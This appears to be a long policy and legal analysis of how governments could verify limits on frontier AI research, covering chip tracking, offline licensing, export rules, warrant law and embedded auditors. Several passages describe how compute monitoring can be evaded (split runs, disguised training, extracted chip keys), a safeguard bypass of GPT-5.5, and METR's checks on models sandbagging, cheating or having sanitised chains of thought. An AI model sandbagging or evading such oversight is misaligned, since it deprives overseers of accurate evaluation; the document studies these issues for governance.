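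Methods that improve many kinds of AI are the hardest to regulate. An *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, may speed up the training of a tumour detector and a frontier model equally. A law could let researchers test a new optimiser on medical images but not on a general-purpose language model. Once they published it, anyone could try it on a language model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers only how governments could check that nobody was doing forbidden research, and leaves open which research to forbid.

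### Checking that researchers comply

Small experiments are easy to hide. Scher cites Barnett's finding that about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which are easier to detect. Because these researchers also need rare skills, Scher estimates that governments would have to monitor only thousands or tens of thousands of people.

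He describes 28 methods, which fall into four groups:

| Target | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, searches, sting operations | Apart from chips, research leaves few physical traces |
| Known developers | Automated code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans, review before publication | Inspectors must confirm that they see everything |
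| Known chips | Checking training runs for new methods, screening requests to models | No use against hidden chips |
| Spread of knowledge and models | Securing algorithms, data and the weights of models that can do AI research | A valuable idea may be short enough to remember |

Scher has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known developers, Scher prefers automated checks, in which an AI system reads a company's code and reports to inspectors only whether it found forbidden research. This protects trade secrets, but inspectors have to be sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody tricked it.

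Inspectors could also examine large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to benefit fully. If the team used a monitored cluster, inspectors could ask where the method came from.

Enforcement wouldn't have to catch everyone, because most people and companies obey criminal laws. Scher speculates that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He is also unsure how well the whole system would work. Hidden data centers are the largest gap, and the methods for checking what chips are doing need much more development. He warns that governments could misuse some of the tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Software that records what scientists do on their computers could be misused in this way.

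Scher writes about countries that do not trust each other. A national regulator would find it easier to police its own companies, because it could use subpoenas and search warrants and would not have to convince a rival state that its investigation was thorough.

### The Atomic Energy Act

American law already restricts nuclear science in this way, though the secrecy began with the physicists themselves. Mark and Scher recount that Leo Szilard and others started withholding papers in 1940 for fear of helping Germany build a bomb. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and relied instead on heavy water, but they could never obtain enough of it.

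Congress made secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The act limits disclosure of "restricted data", meaning all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, or the use of that material to generate energy. Such information is *born secret*, meaning that it is secret without an official having to classify it, even if a university scientist discovers it without government money. It stays secret until officials declassify it.

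Ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency can now classify private AI research, so Congress would have to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act to allow it.

A rule that classified AI research from the moment of its creation, as US law does for nuclear weapons design, would be harder to comply with than the nuclear rule. A graduate student who found a better optimiser on her laptop would be holding a state secret, perhaps without realising it. The rule would also offer less protection, because someone who learned a secret training method could rent the chips to use it, while someone who obtains a secret bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium.

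### The hydrogen bomb article

The federal district court for the Western District of Wisconsin is the only court to have directly tested born secrecy against the First Amendment, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent the Energy Department a copy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that parts of the article were restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine decided to publish anyway, the government sued.

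The defendants argued that all the information was already public. Judge Robert Warren disagreed and barred publication of the article's technical parts. He found that the article could help a medium-sized country get the bomb sooner by steering it away from dead ends, though he did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. He reasoned that wrongly barring publication would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that error, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

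Warren also explained why *New York Times v. United States*, the 1971 Pentagon Papers case in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War, did not decide the matter. He said the history described events at least three years old and threatened little more than embarrassment. Most importantly, no statute had specifically forbidden its publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act forbade publication in the case before him.

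No higher court ruled on the injunction, and the decision binds no other court. Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc* reports that other newspapers published the secret, the government gave up, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979. Warren's order had delayed it by about six months. The injunction against one magazine did not stop other people from publishing the same information, and today they could do so online within minutes.

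### Patent secrecy and export rules

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publication would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it. An order can cover inventions made without government money, and the inventor can claim compensation. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering an encryption device. Officials withdrew it after his university protested.

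The act would do little for a slowdown because it covers only inventions that somebody tries to patent, and developers can keep their training methods as trade secrets instead. A limit on publication also slows competitors who would have read the paper, but it does not stop the company that made the discovery from using it.

Export rules can restrict what a laboratory shows its foreign employees, but they generally exempt published information and research that scientists intend to publish. A laboratory can therefore avoid the restrictions by publishing its findings, even though a slowdown requires limiting their spread.

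### A publication ban in court

A ban on publishing research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts almost never allow. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned an order shutting down a scandal-mongering newspaper. The Court accepted that a government might block publication of troop ships' sailing dates in wartime, but it allowed few other exceptions.

The usual test for a government ban on publication comes from the Pentagon Papers case. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by one other justice, wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. To ban an AI paper, the government would have to prove each part of that phrase.

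Irreparability is the easiest for the government to show, because nobody can recall a method after thousands of people have read it. Immediacy is harder, because readers would need time to test the method and train a model with it, and the model would then have to cause harm. Directness is harder still, since other people would have to decide to build and run that model. Most papers also contribute very little. If hundreds of them together produce a threefold gain in a year, the government can't show that any single one would cause a catastrophe. It would have a better case against a discovery as important as the transformer, but few people recognised how important the transformer paper was when it appeared.

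*Progressive* partly supports the government's position, because Warren treated shortening the path to a hydrogen bomb as direct and immediate damage, and a slowdown is also meant to prevent acceleration. But the hydrogen bomb's destructive power was not in doubt. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, thought a restraint on AI research would need hard evidence, and that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destructive power. The Hugging Face attack in 2026 strengthened the evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but it didn't show that publishing a particular method would cause a disaster.

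The government could instead rely on consent. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publication. Scientists who joined a secret government project could make the same promise, but this approach would not cover a university or company that wanted nothing from the government.

### Restricting experiments instead

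Limits on experiments have a better chance in court than limits on publication. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. It held that the government may restrict conduct that also expresses an idea if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing the idea and the restriction goes no further than necessary. A law could, for example, forbid anyone to test new training methods for general-purpose models on more than eight chips, while leaving researchers free to write, teach and argue about those methods.

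Developers would respond by citing *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Court said that creating and spreading information are both speech. They could argue that an experiment creates information and that the government is banning it because of what people would learn. This argument is stronger against a research limit than against a training ceiling, which targets a dangerous system rather than knowledge. Legislators could weaken the argument by basing the limit on how many chips an experiment uses and how capable the resulting model is. But such a rule would exempt small experiments, which produce many of the discoveries that make the compute ceiling less effective.

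Biology has tried limiting both research and publication. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists agreed on safety rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the US government then made similar rules a condition of its grants. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to omit details of experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily between ferrets. The board reversed its position within months, and both papers appeared in 2012. The rules on experiments lasted much longer. Grants would give the government less influence over frontier AI, though, because companies pay for most of that research.

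### Lost safety research and emigration

A ban on capability research would cover some safety research, since the two overlap. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method of training models on people's ratings of their behaviour, partly to make AI do what people want. The method later helped turn language models into useful chatbots. A regulator reviewing the research plan in advance would have struggled to classify it as safety or capability research. Rejecting the plan would have prevented a commercial breakthrough and one of the main techniques for making models follow instructions.

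Secrecy would make the remaining research worse, because outsiders could not find its mistakes. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) acknowledges the objections that restricting access concentrates power and may delay defenses against misuse. It suggests *structured access*, in which approved researchers can work with a system without receiving everything needed to copy it. This would preserve some outside scrutiny, but officials or companies would choose the researchers.

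Researchers might also leave. Barnett warns that interviews would stop working if scientists moved to countries that refused to cooperate. In the 1990s some American encryption companies developed products abroad to avoid export controls. Congress could apply a research ban to Americans wherever they work. The export rules of October 2022 set a precedent by barring Americans from supporting certain Chinese chip factories without a licence. But many people at American developers are foreign, and Congress would have much less power over foreign scientists who went home. If they continued the same research elsewhere, the United States would lose their skills and gain little delay.

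### When AI systems do the research

For now, forbidden research usually requires both chips and human experts. Scher expects it to require only chips once models can do the experts' work. A secret project would then have fewer employees who might report it, and interviews with researchers would reveal less. AI systems are easy to copy, and small ones can run on consumer hardware.

A regulator could monitor AI systems more closely than people, because AI systems have no privacy of their own and, as Mark and Scher expect, courts are unlikely to grant them independent speech rights. The regulator could require companies to screen all requests to their AI systems for forbidden research, or require chips to run only approved models. But users would still have rights, and some would disguise their requests. Scher notes that the closest precedent for approved-model chips is copy protection on films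 and music, which has a poor record.

He would rather prevent developers from building models that can do AI research. One possible rule would limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research. This rule could fail because testers cannot yet prove that a model lacks an ability. It would also come too late for any capable model whose weights had already spread. Congress would have to restrict models that can do AI research before it restricted human researchers, or at the same time, because a developer could otherwise obey a ban on human research by giving the work to its models.

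## Tracking chips and measuring their use

A compute ceiling, a compute ration and a training licence all depend on officials knowing who has AI chips and how they are used. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it typically averages about 40% of that speed in a large training run because it is often idle until data arrives. At that average speed, 30,000 chips take about 96 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Sixteen chips take about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations.

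Thirty thousand AI chips are hard to hide because they fill a large building and draw roughly 40 megawatts, but sixteen fit in one rack and use less power than a fast car charger. A tracking law has to set the number of chips at which it applies somewhere between these two, and enforcement gets much harder as that threshold falls.

### From the factory to the register

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. These companies' records would show how many chips exist, and the companies could give each chip a serial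 number before it left the factory. An American regulator could demand Nvidia's records directly, but would need Taiwan's cooperation to inspect TSMC's factories there.

Sales records show who bought each chip. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) found no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. But the first buyer may be a server maker that sells to a distributor, which sells to a data center, and the manufacturer may lose track of the chip along the way.

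A national registry would also make every later owner report, much as states make car owners register a change of title. Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to list its chip clusters, with their location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It would have to update the list at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so an owner could not write off good chips as scrap and move them.

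A registry that covered only new chips would miss the ones already sold. The danger depends on how many chips are missing, not on their share of the total. If a country had five million chips and registered 99% of them, the other 50,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Officials could trace older chips through sales records, electricity use and interviews with the technicians who build data centers. MIRI's researchers expect that sites with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and that sites with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

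### Checking where the chips are

Owners can lie to a registry, so officials need a way to check that a chip is where its owner claims. One method times a message to the chip and back. A trusted server in Singapore, for example, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within four milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 600 kilometers away. A reply from a chip in Beijing would take at least about 30 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive faster than light allows.

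*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check fails if someone extracts the key from the chip and puts it in another device near the server. Preventing that requires tamper-resistant hardware. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated hardware-based location tracking at low readiness.

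Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips are. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips, and lawmakers want to attach parts of it to the annual defense bill.

Inspectors can visit a data center to compare its chips with the register, but they cannot visit every site at once. Electricity meters run continuously and would reveal a large undeclared site, but not what it was computing, because a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run. Ansari found no published figure for how often power-based detection raises a false alarm.

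Data center operators could also report their own computing capacity. Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, the capacity of 100,000 of the chips described above. A cluster of 30,000 chips fell well below that threshold but could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. Officials would have learned of such a run only if the developer obeyed a separate duty to report it.

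### Identifying customers and their work

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, which already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, so a provider could notice one without reading the customer's code. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. With a warning at 10%, a customer using 30,000 chips would trigger it in about ten days.

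The provider also has to know who the customer is. Banks must find out who really controls an account, and a similar *know-your-customer* rule for computing would require providers to check a client's owners, key staff and stated purpose. Even experienced banks get this wrong. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, note that the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for systemic failures in such checks.

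A customer could stay below a reporting threshold by dividing a large run among several providers. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations becomes 58 runs of 10²². No single provider would see anything unusual. The regulator could add the pieces together only if providers also reported customers below the threshold. Companies that own their data centers have no provider to report them, so the law would have to require them to report their own use.

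Software can also estimate whether chips are training a model or running one from their power draw, network traffic and internal activity. Ansari describes one set of tests in which such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Suppose a regulator used it on 10,000 large jobs, ten of them illegal, and it misclassified 5% of the legal jobs and 5% of the illegal ones. It would flag nine or ten of the illegal jobs, along with about 500 legal ones. That many false alarms would be tolerable if each flag led to a phone call, but not if it led to an automatic shutdown.

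The 95% figure comes from operators who were not trying to fool the software. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their training. One safeguard is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training normally requires much faster communication than inference. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research that trained comparable models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify, because much of the work consists of running the model on practice tasks. And the classifier cannot distinguish inference for customers from inference for the company's own researchers, so under a compute ration, auditors inside the company would have to check this.

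In a more reliable check, operators would declare every job and inspectors would rerun a sample on chips they trusted. If the declared code and data did not produce the declared result, the operator would have to explain why. Researchers have proposed formal versions of this check, in which the developer saves copies of the model during training for inspectors to test, but no version yet works at frontier scale.

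### Offline licences and the Compute Pause Button

Chips could in principle measure their own use. The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. Ansari describes a more secure design that scatters 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Developing the design would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four. If Congress ordered them in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and 2035.

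*Offline licensing* would give each chip an allowance of operations. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop, or in one design slow to 1% of normal speed, until its owner obtained a new licence signed with the regulator's secret key. The owner could load the licence from a physical device, so the scheme could cover even chips with no internet connection. Intel has similarly charged customers to unlock processor features after they bought the chip.

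Al Ramiah and colleagues include offline licensing in their "Compute Pause Button", a plan to let governments halt large training runs by cutting off access to computing power. The plan also includes a chip registry, customer checks, export controls and quotas on chip production. They expect manufacturers could develop a basic form of offline licensing within a year and install it on existing chips through a software update, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low.

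An allowance limits how many operations a chip performs, whatever they are used for. Over 30 days at 40% use, a chip performs about 10²¹ operations. If 30,000 chips each had that allowance, they could together complete almost a third of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A licence that allows enough operations for ordinary customer service therefore also allows a good deal of training, unless the regulator also knows which chips are working together.

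Refusing to renew the licences would also stop the chips' other work, including running a hospital's software. It would take effect only as the allowances ran out, which could take a month. Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner, but then a breakdown at the licensing office could shut down the country's AI services within days. The signing key would be an obvious target for thieves, and whoever controlled it would have great power over the industry. Some designs require several governments to approve a licence, and a national law could similarly divide the key among several agencies.

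How secure the hardware must be depends on who might attack it. Ansari expects ordinary companies to attack mainly the software, while a government with a specialist laboratory could alter individual chips but not thousands of them. A national slowdown would mostly have to guard against companies, so seals that reveal tampering might be enough if inspectors checked them.

The readiness ratings in this table are Ansari's. "Near-term" means that a tool needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

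| Tool | What the regulator learns | Readiness | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and trade data | Where chips are going in bulk | Works now | Individual resales |
| Chip registry | Who holds each declared chip | Near-term | Older chips and false entries |
| Location check by software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Who uses it, and for what |
| Power monitoring | That a large computing site exists | Works now, coarsely | Small sites; the type of work |
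| Physical inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Works now | Whatever happens between visits |
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours for each customer | Works now | Privately owned chips; divided runs |
| Customer identification | Who controls an account | Near-term | Good front companies |
| Workload classification | Training or inference | Works now if operators cooperate | Disguised training |
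| Metering and licences built into chips | Operations performed, with power to stop them | Needs research and development | The purpose of the work |

Ansari warns legislators against laws that assume what the last row describes already exists, because nobody could enforce them. A slowdown that began in 2027 would have to rely on registers, bills, meters and inspectors.

### Whether MIRI's thresholds fit together

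MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for runs above 10²², and monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s. At 40% use, 16 H100s would reach the approval threshold in about 18 days. The draft gives shorter times, 7.3 days for 10²² and two years for 10²⁴, because it assumes 50% use and lower-precision arithmetic, which the H100 does twice as fast. By either estimate, a team with one unmonitored cluster could break the approval rule within three weeks but would need years to train a banned model from scratch.

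The cluster limit does less to enforce a third threshold, the draft's ban on further training above 10²³ operations for models that existed before the agreement. Sixteen chips could pass that threshold in about 73 days on the draft's assumptions, or six months at the slower rate. A team could download a powerful open-weight model and improve it illegally without owning a cluster that it had to declare. To make such a run take two years as well, the cluster limit would have to be fewer than two chips. That would bring many small laboratories under inspection, and officials could not find them all.

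A hundred permitted sites with 16 chips each could use distributed training to reach 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days, if the slow links between them caused no delay. The draft forbids this by treating chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, and it limits the memory of an unmonitored cluster to make the method harder. But enforcement depends on someone noticing the purchases. The 1,600 chips would cost about $50 million at the draft's 2025 price, and they could be bought in orders small enough to avoid suspicion. The draft calls only for "reasonable efforts" by governments to monitor sales, and it rejects registering every chip. A registry that recorded each sale would help governments notice such purchases, but it would also create paperwork for buyers who pose no danger.

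A national law that capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP could set a much higher limit on clusters. A run of that size would take about 8,000 chips a year to complete, and 1,000 chips almost eight years. Congress could start by requiring registration of clusters above 1,000 chips, which would exempt most universities, and lower both the limit and the ceiling as methods improved.

### Smuggled and rented chips

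*Untracked compute* means AI chips whose location or use the regulator does not know. Some are smuggled, and Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no financial or shipping records. He adds that a government expecting a ban might secretly stockpile chips, or refuse to let inspectors into its military data centers.

US export controls on China are the closest thing to a test of chip tracking, and their record is mixed. Ansari quotes one researcher's view that the amount of smuggling is relatively small. Trade figures are harder to interpret. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips after Washington tightened its controls. Some of those chips may have gone on to China, but Chinese companies rented many of them over the internet. Renting appeared to be legal, because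 a 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China but left unclear whether renting counted.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that was one of Nvidia's major customers, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months on suspicion of smuggling. Then Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them, until 23 November 2026.

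If that account is right, officials had suspected the company long before they restricted it, and better tracking would not have prevented the delay. A chip-tracking statute could set a deadline for the agency to act on a suspected diversion or explain to Congress why it has not.

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on rented chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if the data center starts serving such a customer.

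The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which equals about 758 H100s. At 40% use, they could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 38 days, but a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take more than ten years. The rule allows a Chinese company to rent enough chips for modest training but blocks frontier training at a single site. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that data centers count together if they are linked and share work. A company might still rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected operators. Training one model across all of them would arguably link them, but the operators might not know it was happening.

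Suppliers must do much of the checking. They must keep records of how a data center checks its customers, and if the data center refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. Some host countries may also help with the checking. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use.

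The rule may not survive a lawsuit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce used to advise that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Commerce had also supported the remote-access bill that the House passed in January, but it now maintains that renting advanced AI chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Congress could settle the matter by defining a regulated transfer to include "providing the use of computing capacity, whether or not the provider transfers any chip, software or data".

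### Inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, with up to six months in jail for owners who refused. The city could still require hotels to keep registers, but it had to let owners ask a neutral official to review a demand before it punished them for refusing. A law that let inspectors demand a data center's chip register on the spot would have the same fault.

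The statute could satisfy *Patel* with a clause like this: "The operator shall produce the records within five days of a written demand, unless within that time it asks an administrative judge to review the demand. It shall preserve the records until the judge decides." Few operators would seek review of a routine demand, so the delay would usually be short.

Courts more readily allow warrantless inspections in industries that the government has long regulated closely. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicle parts. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the state had a substantial interest in preventing car theft, surprise inspections were necessary to prevent it, and the statute gave owners notice of inspections and limited their time, place and scope.

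A chip-tracking law could satisfy those three conditions, but the government would first have to show that AI data centers are a closely regulated industry. In *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Data centers have no comparable history of inspection. The Court refused to add hotels partly because they pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare, and the government's best argument would be that a site that could train a dangerous model does pose such a risk. That argument would be easier to make for a site with 30,000 chips than for one with 17.

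Congress does not have to rely entirely on that argument. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court required workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant if an owner refused entry. They could get one by showing that they had chosen the site under a neutral plan, without showing that the owner had probably broken the law. A judge could issue the warrant without telling the owner, so surprise inspections would remain possible. A suitable clause might read: "If the operator refuses entry, a judge shall issue a warrant on proof that the agency selected the site under its published inspection plan. Inspectors may count chips, read meters and examine seals, but may not open customers' files."

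Some slowdown rules would require inspectors to be on site all the time. MIRI's draft cites two American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal meat inspectors on site. A licence to run a very large cluster could also require the constant presence of inspectors. This requirement should apply only to the licensed site, so that applying for a licence does not open the company's other offices to searches.

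### Cloud customers' records

A customer may object even if the cloud provider cooperates. Under *United States v. Miller* (1976), people generally have no Fourth Amendment claim over records that a business keeps about them, such as bank statements. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. The police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's location records from his phone companies without a warrant, and the Supreme Court held that they needed one because the records gave a detailed picture of his life. The Court called its decision narrow and said it did not question the rule for ordinary business records.

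A monthly total of chip-hours looks much more like a bank statement than a record of someone's movements. The location of a chip bolted into a rack also reveals little about anyone's private life. But a court would probably require a warrant for prompts, code and training data, since they can contain a customer's private thoughts or medical records. A reporting law would be safest if it covered only the customer's identity, the number and type of chips, the hours of use and whether the work was training or inference.

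Even those reports could conflict with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, which includes most cloud providers. It generally forbids them to give the government information about a customer without the customer's consent, a subpoena or a court order. A provider that sent the regulator monthly reports under an ordinary agency rule might therefore violate the act. Congress could add an express exception: "Notwithstanding section 2702 of title 18, a covered provider shall report each customer's identity and computing use. This section does not authorize disclosure of the contents of any file or communication without a warrant."

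Commercial secrets also need protection, because a competitor could work out from chip-hours alone when a developer had started a large run and roughly when it would finish. The Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose such information without legal authority. A tracking statute could also exempt the reports from public records requests and bar other agencies from using them for unrelated purposes, such as tax or immigration enforcement. Reports on European customers could conflict with EU privacy law, which restricts transfers of personal data to the United States. Providers could reduce the conflict by reporting a corporate customer's total use without naming the employees who ran the jobs.

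## Auditors inside the companies

Chip records can show that a company ran 700,000 chips on jobs it labelled "customer inference", but not who received the answers. If 1% of those chips, or 7,000, were secretly generating training data, they would be hard to notice in the total. Yet if the company owned a million chips and the law let it use 5% of them for research, the extra 7,000 would add 14% to its 50,000 research chips.

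The label "safety research" is just as hard to check from outside, because chips draw the same power whether the work makes a model safer or more capable. Officials also could not use a power meter to enforce a rule against research with new models, because it cannot show which model wrote the code for an experiment.

Outsiders may not know that a model exists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. The company also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. No chip register or electricity bill would have revealed either fact. Anthropic volunteered both, but a company breaking a slowdown law would have no reason to do so.

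### How an embedded auditor would check a limit

An embedded auditor would probably begin with the *scheduler*, the software that assigns chips to jobs. Its log records who started each job, what program and model it ran, and how many chips it used. She would compare the log's total with the chip register and the electricity meters to check that the company had not left jobs out. Then she would pick chip-hours at random and trace each one to its purpose.

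If 1% of the chip-hours labelled as customer inference are falsely labelled, an auditor who samples 300 at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If she recognises only half of the false ones she sees, she needs to sample about 600 for the same chance of catching one. She should sample chip-hours rather than jobs, because a sample of jobs could miss one enormous false job among millions of small genuine ones.

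A genuine customer has a contract, pays for the service and keeps the answers. The auditor would therefore trace the payments and check whether any answers had ended up in the company's training data. Some of these checks involve looking at what customers do, which raises privacy problems. Anthropic has run a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR studied its usage data under privacy protections. A similar tool might tell an auditor how much of a customer's traffic looked like practice problems for training, without showing her the conversations. The AI Futures Project adds that AI systems could do some of the reading, since a company can wipe an AI auditor's memory afterwards.

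The project's main proposal for safety research is compulsory publication. Its alternative is to have auditors estimate how much the company's best models would gain from adopting the findings, and adjust the safety share accordingly. That estimate would be rough. Auditors could more easily check later whether the company had adopted the findings, because the changes would appear in the code for its next training run.

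The auditor also needs to test models before release, in the version the company will actually use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way around all the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration.

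Models that underperform on purpose are harder to evaluate. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two checks for this in GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions meant to show that the results were not misleading. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, though it caught the model cheating many times. Both checks depend on the company, because the chain of thought is poor evidence if the developer has trained the model to make it look innocent, and the checklist helps only if the developer's answers are accurate. An auditor with access to the training records could verify those answers.

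### What the companies have agreed to

In September, Amodei pledged to admit evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman matched the pledge. The White House accord also committed its signatories to external auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have since carried out the idea very differently.

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and the internal tools that its own risk assessors use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), METR may publish its assessments and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic's employees may talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the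 architecture of Anthropic's models.

Those exceptions are reasonable for a review of safety practices, but they would be a serious problem under a slowdown. An auditor who can't see customer data will struggle to confirm that customer inference is genuine, and one who can't see the architecture may miss a forbidden new method.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short pilots (four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce), assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although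 it can say when OpenAI has refused. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the task closest to policing a slowdown.

### What METR has been able to conclude

METR has reviewed frontier developers more often than almost anyone else, and its conclusions have depended on what each company chose to share. For its review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key staff. It then read an unredacted version of the next report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in some places.

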